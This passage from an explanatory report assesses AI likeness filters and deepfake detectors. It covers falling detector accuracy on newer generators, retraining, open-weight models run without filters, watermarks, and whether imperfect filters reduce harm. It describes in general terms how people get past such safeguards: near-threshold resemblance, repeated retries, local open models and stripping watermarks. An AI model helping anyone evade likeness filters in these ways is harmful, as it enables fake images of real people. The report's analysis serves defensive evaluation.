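The theorem is much more hopeful for identity filters, which have to separate pictures of the singer from pictures of everyone else. As generators improve, generated pictures of each person become more like real photos of that person, so pictures of the singer and pictures of other women don't converge. With a perfect generator, the TV between the two groups would equal that for real photographs, which is close to 1 if the photos are good and the singer has no twin.

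As image generators improve, a likeness filter's miss rate should fall towards that of ordinary face recognition. A weaker generator may get a singer's nose wrong and produce a face that her fans recognise but the software scores just below the threshold. A better generator gets the nose right, which raises the score.

Recognising whose voice a clone copies is a different task from detecting that it is synthetic. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people listened to clones made with a commercial system. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, but were right only about 60% of the time about whether a voice was AI-generated. The experiment tested people rather than software, and the 80% figure doesn't show how often they would also have accepted a stranger's voice. Still,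 the clones were often convincing enough to pass as real, and listeners could usually recognise whose voices they copied.

Deepfake detectors must handle generators that other companies release without warning. But a company that runs a generator can test its likeness check on its own new model before launch, and delay the launch if the check misses too much.

Detection works best for a photorealistic picture of someone on a protected list, and is harder when the resemblance is partial. A user may want a voice that is almost Scarlett Johansson's, and a better generator can produce exactly the resemblance requested, even one just below the detection threshold. Better generators could therefore produce more borderline cases, and their higher quality doesn't help settle whether such a voice depicts her.

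Better generators don't make caricatures much easier to recognise either, because a more skilful caricature isn't necessarily closer to a photograph. Developers could instead train recognition models on drawings.

Better generators only make things worse for people who aren't on any list, such as the brother in the birthday picture. The filter misses his likeness however accurate it is, and a more accurate one is more convincing to his friends.

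Better generators also produce more likenesses for filters to catch, as Imagen 4 did when given descriptions of celebrities in the Sony AI benchmark. If a filter kept missing the same share, the number of missed likenesses would rise in proportion.

### How detectors do on newer fakes

Detectors of synthetic media do much worse on fakes unlike those in their training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material that people flagged as suspicious in 2024 on social media or TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites in 52 languages. The average AUROC of open detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic test data in the detectors' original papers.

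The table shows the open detector that did best after retraining in each medium, next to the best commercial one:

| Medium | Original test data | 2024 material | After retraining on part of it | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues estimate is the minimum for trained human analysts. The audio results may overstate the accuracy of the commercial products, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

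New generators explain only part of the fall. People tend to submit a video to a detection service when they can't tell whether it is real, so the collection has more hard cases than usual. It also contains a lot of material that academic datasets leave out. Even after retraining, audio detectors were 18 percentage points less accurate on clips with background music. Video detectors had trouble when only one of several faces was fake.

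Detection results are even worse for new video generators. Shykula and colleagues collected 271 real clips of people speaking and made 2,420 synthetic ones with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of face manipulations from 2019. The detectors had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on a newer set of face swaps and talking faces, but none exceeded 0.70 on the study's own clips, and the one that had scored 0.94 fell to 0.50. Human volunteers did little better, catching 52.6% of the fakes.

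Some results were far below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The detector Effort had an AUROC of 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine, so it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real clip. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.86, so the Grok clips were quite different from real ones, but the detector had learned to treat the difference as a sign that a clip was real. The low score therefore reflects a failure of training and is not evidence that the generator had reached the theoretical limit.

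Training data is also the most likely reason the image contest went so much better. The winners trained on millions of images, including output from recent commercial generators such as Nano Banana Pro, so the generators in the test weren't entirely unfamiliar. But another team, which used only the official training images and an older public collection, still had an AUROC of 0.995 on unmodified images, though its score fell to 0.834 on distorted ones. Compression and blurring now seem to be a bigger problem for image detectors than new generators are.

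How unfamiliar a fake is to a detector matters more than how old it is. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports tests of one detector on 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. The detector did somewhat worse on newer generators, and its confidence scores were less reliable on them. But the link between a generator's age and the reliability of these scores almost vanished (the correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.01) once the researchers accounted for how well the detector could recognise each generator's fakes. With only 21 generators, the test could easily have missed a small effect of age. Speech detectors show the same pattern, since the best ASVspoof 5 systems did worse on recordings older than those in the competition.

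### How long retraining lasts

Retraining detectors works, at least for fakes like those in the new training data. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and manipulated webcam videos, which they estimate are about six months apart in technology. A fairly simple detector trained on the first version had an AUROC of 0.997 on that version and caught 98.7% of its fakes. On the second version, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.902 and it caught only 64.2% of the fakes. A detector trained on the second version caught 99.2%.

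A detector that misses about one fake in 80 may miss more than one in three half a year later. This is probably close to a bad case, because the second version also introduced a new type of fake, videos made from a single photo, and used none of the exact generation tools from the first. Repairing the detector took more than 13,000 labelled training videos, and a company would have to collect a new set for the next change.

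Training on newer data doesn't guarantee accuracy on older material either. The detector trained on the second version caught 97.8% of the older fakes but wrongly flagged about 24% of the older genuine videos. A service that updates its detector has to keep testing it on ordinary recordings to avoid wrongly flagging honest customers.

BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, tries to update its detectors continuously. It takes part in an open competition that rewards some participants for producing fakes and others for detecting them, and it regularly builds new detectors from the results. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), Miyachi and Uys of BitMind tested successive versions on recent generators that were absent from the training data of the oldest version, from November 2025. Two updates raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936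 for video. The later versions had been trained on other output from these generators, so the test measures how well BitMind catches up with new generators rather than whether it can anticipate them.

The same company provides the best figures on how a detector performs over a few weeks. It froze its detectors on April 15, 2026, and tested them on fakes made ten to twelve weeks later. They caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. Over the three weeks of the test, the detection rate fell by about one percentage point for images and rose by more than two for videos, so there was no clear decline. Because the test included no genuine media, it couldn't measure false alarms.

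A new detector can still perform poorly, though. On the videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024, BitMind's April 2026 model had an AUROC of 0.822, only slightly above the best commercial result from December 2024. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real clips, it caught 24% of the fakes. The detector was nearly two years newer than the videos, so its age can't fully explain the misses. To their credit, Miyachi and Uys published this figure about their own product.

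Evidence is mixed on whether training a detector on today's generators prepares it for future ones. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) ran more than 600 simulations in which small detectors learned from datasets in the order of their release. With suitable methods, the detectors could be updated efficiently without forgetting most of what they had learned, but their AUROC on later datasets they had not yet trained on was about 0.5, roughly chance level. They propose that every generator leaves its own signature, so learning one doesn't help a detector recognise the next.

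That conclusion is too strong, because the detectors were small enough to run on a phone and the datasets differed in subject as well as generator, changing from face swaps to pictures of everyday scenes. Shykula and colleagues found a lot of transfer between generators when they retrained one detector on a small set of clips from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Google's Veo 3.1, neither of which it had trained on. On Kling 3.0 it stayed at about 0.70. Training on a different open generator, LTX 2.3, lowered the average AUROC across all generators.

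Training a detector on some generators sometimes helps it detect fakes from others, but nobody can yet predict which generators will provide this benefit. For now, a company that relies on a deepfake detector should plan to retrain it every few months and test it on important new generators as they appear.

### Models that run without the company's filter

A filter on a hosted service works only if people use that service. In the Sony AI benchmark, the eleven commercial services refused between about 1% and about 50% of all prompts. The three open-weight models, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Sigma, refused none when the researchers ran them locally. Hoag and colleagues found no sign of a separate check on prompts or pictures, though they note that such models may still have learned to avoid some content.

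A developer can publish a filter with a model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use the filter. Without the filter, the only protection left is what the developer trained into the model, and further training may undo that.

The best open models are behind the best hosted ones, but not by enough to make them harmless. In August 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated LTX 2.3 at 1,120 for video quality and Grok Imagine at 1,221. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means viewers would prefer the Grok video about 64% of the time. Yet the volunteers couldn't tell real clips from those LTX 2.3 made from a starting picture. They were mostly watching strangers, so the clips might not have fooled a speaker's friends.

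Watermarks and provenance records don't fill this gap. A watermark makes generated files different from real ones, which keeps TV high even if the content looks perfect, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection. But the generator has to add the mark. Richings and colleagues argue that the approach depends on nearly every developer taking part, which they consider unrealistic, and that attackers will try to remove or imitate the marks. Even a mark that survives every attack contains no information about consent.

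### Whether imperfect filters still reduce harm

One view is that a filter with so many ways around it mostly inconveniences honest users. A person can keep trying until a request gets through, or switch to an open model. The filter still blocks lookalikes and licensed projects, and the company can advertise a safeguard that doesn't stop the people most likely to do damage.

The case for filters is that most users aren't that persistent. Hoag and colleagues distinguish people who set out to produce protected content from those who produce it by accident. Someone who asks for "a jazz singer" and gets a famous face has no reason to try to get around the filter. A filter can also stop someone who asks for a cruel picture on impulse and would drop the idea after a refusal.

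Which side is right depends on how concentrated the harm is. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful picture of someone. Of these, 900 try once and give up if refused, and the other 100 switch to an open model. A filter that catches 95% of attempts reduces the number of people who succeed from 1,000 to 145. But if each of the persistent 100 makes 100 pictures and everyone else makes one, the number of pictures falls by only about 8%, from 10,900 to 10,045.

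The Grok scandal is some of the best evidence on this question. People could already run open models at home, yet a convenient tool on a popular social network led to an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. This suggests that much of the harm comes from people who use whatever tool is easiest, and that even an imperfect filter on the largest services would prevent a lot of it. Such a filter would do very little to protect a woman whose former partner is determined to make fake pictures of her and has a computer that can run an open model.
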